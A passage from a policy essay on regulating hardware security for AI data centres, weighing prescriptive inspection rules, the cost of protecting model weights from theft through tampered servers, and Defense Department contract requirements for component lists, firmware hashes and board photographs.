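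Companies may also do only what the rule requires. RAND warns that a very prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's own weaknesses. Attackers can also learn from a published inspection procedure which parts of the server nobody will examine. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a speaker from IAPS says that much of the technology for attestation and physical security more or less exists, but that governments cannot mandate it until somebody writes precise standards.

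The best argument for stricter rules is that the buyer does not bear all the harm. If a thief copies a powerful model through a tampered server, the company loses its investment, but the thief may also use the model in ways that harm other people. IAPS expects private firms to spend too little on security for this reason. The experts RAND consulted for its 2026 report mostly agreed that strong protection was expensive, but disagreed over whether it was worth the disruption. A company making that decision alone will give more weight to its own delays than to other people's losses.

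Rules can also get small buyers the signed component lists, firmware hashes and board photographs that they couldn't obtain on their own. If the Defense Department required these records in its contracts under section 1513, manufacturers would have to build systems to produce them, and could then offer them to other customers at little extra cost. This would help buyers more than banning another supplier, because the records would describe the actual machine delivered. It would also cost the department less than inspecting every server itself, though it would still need to test some deliveries to check whether the records were reliable.
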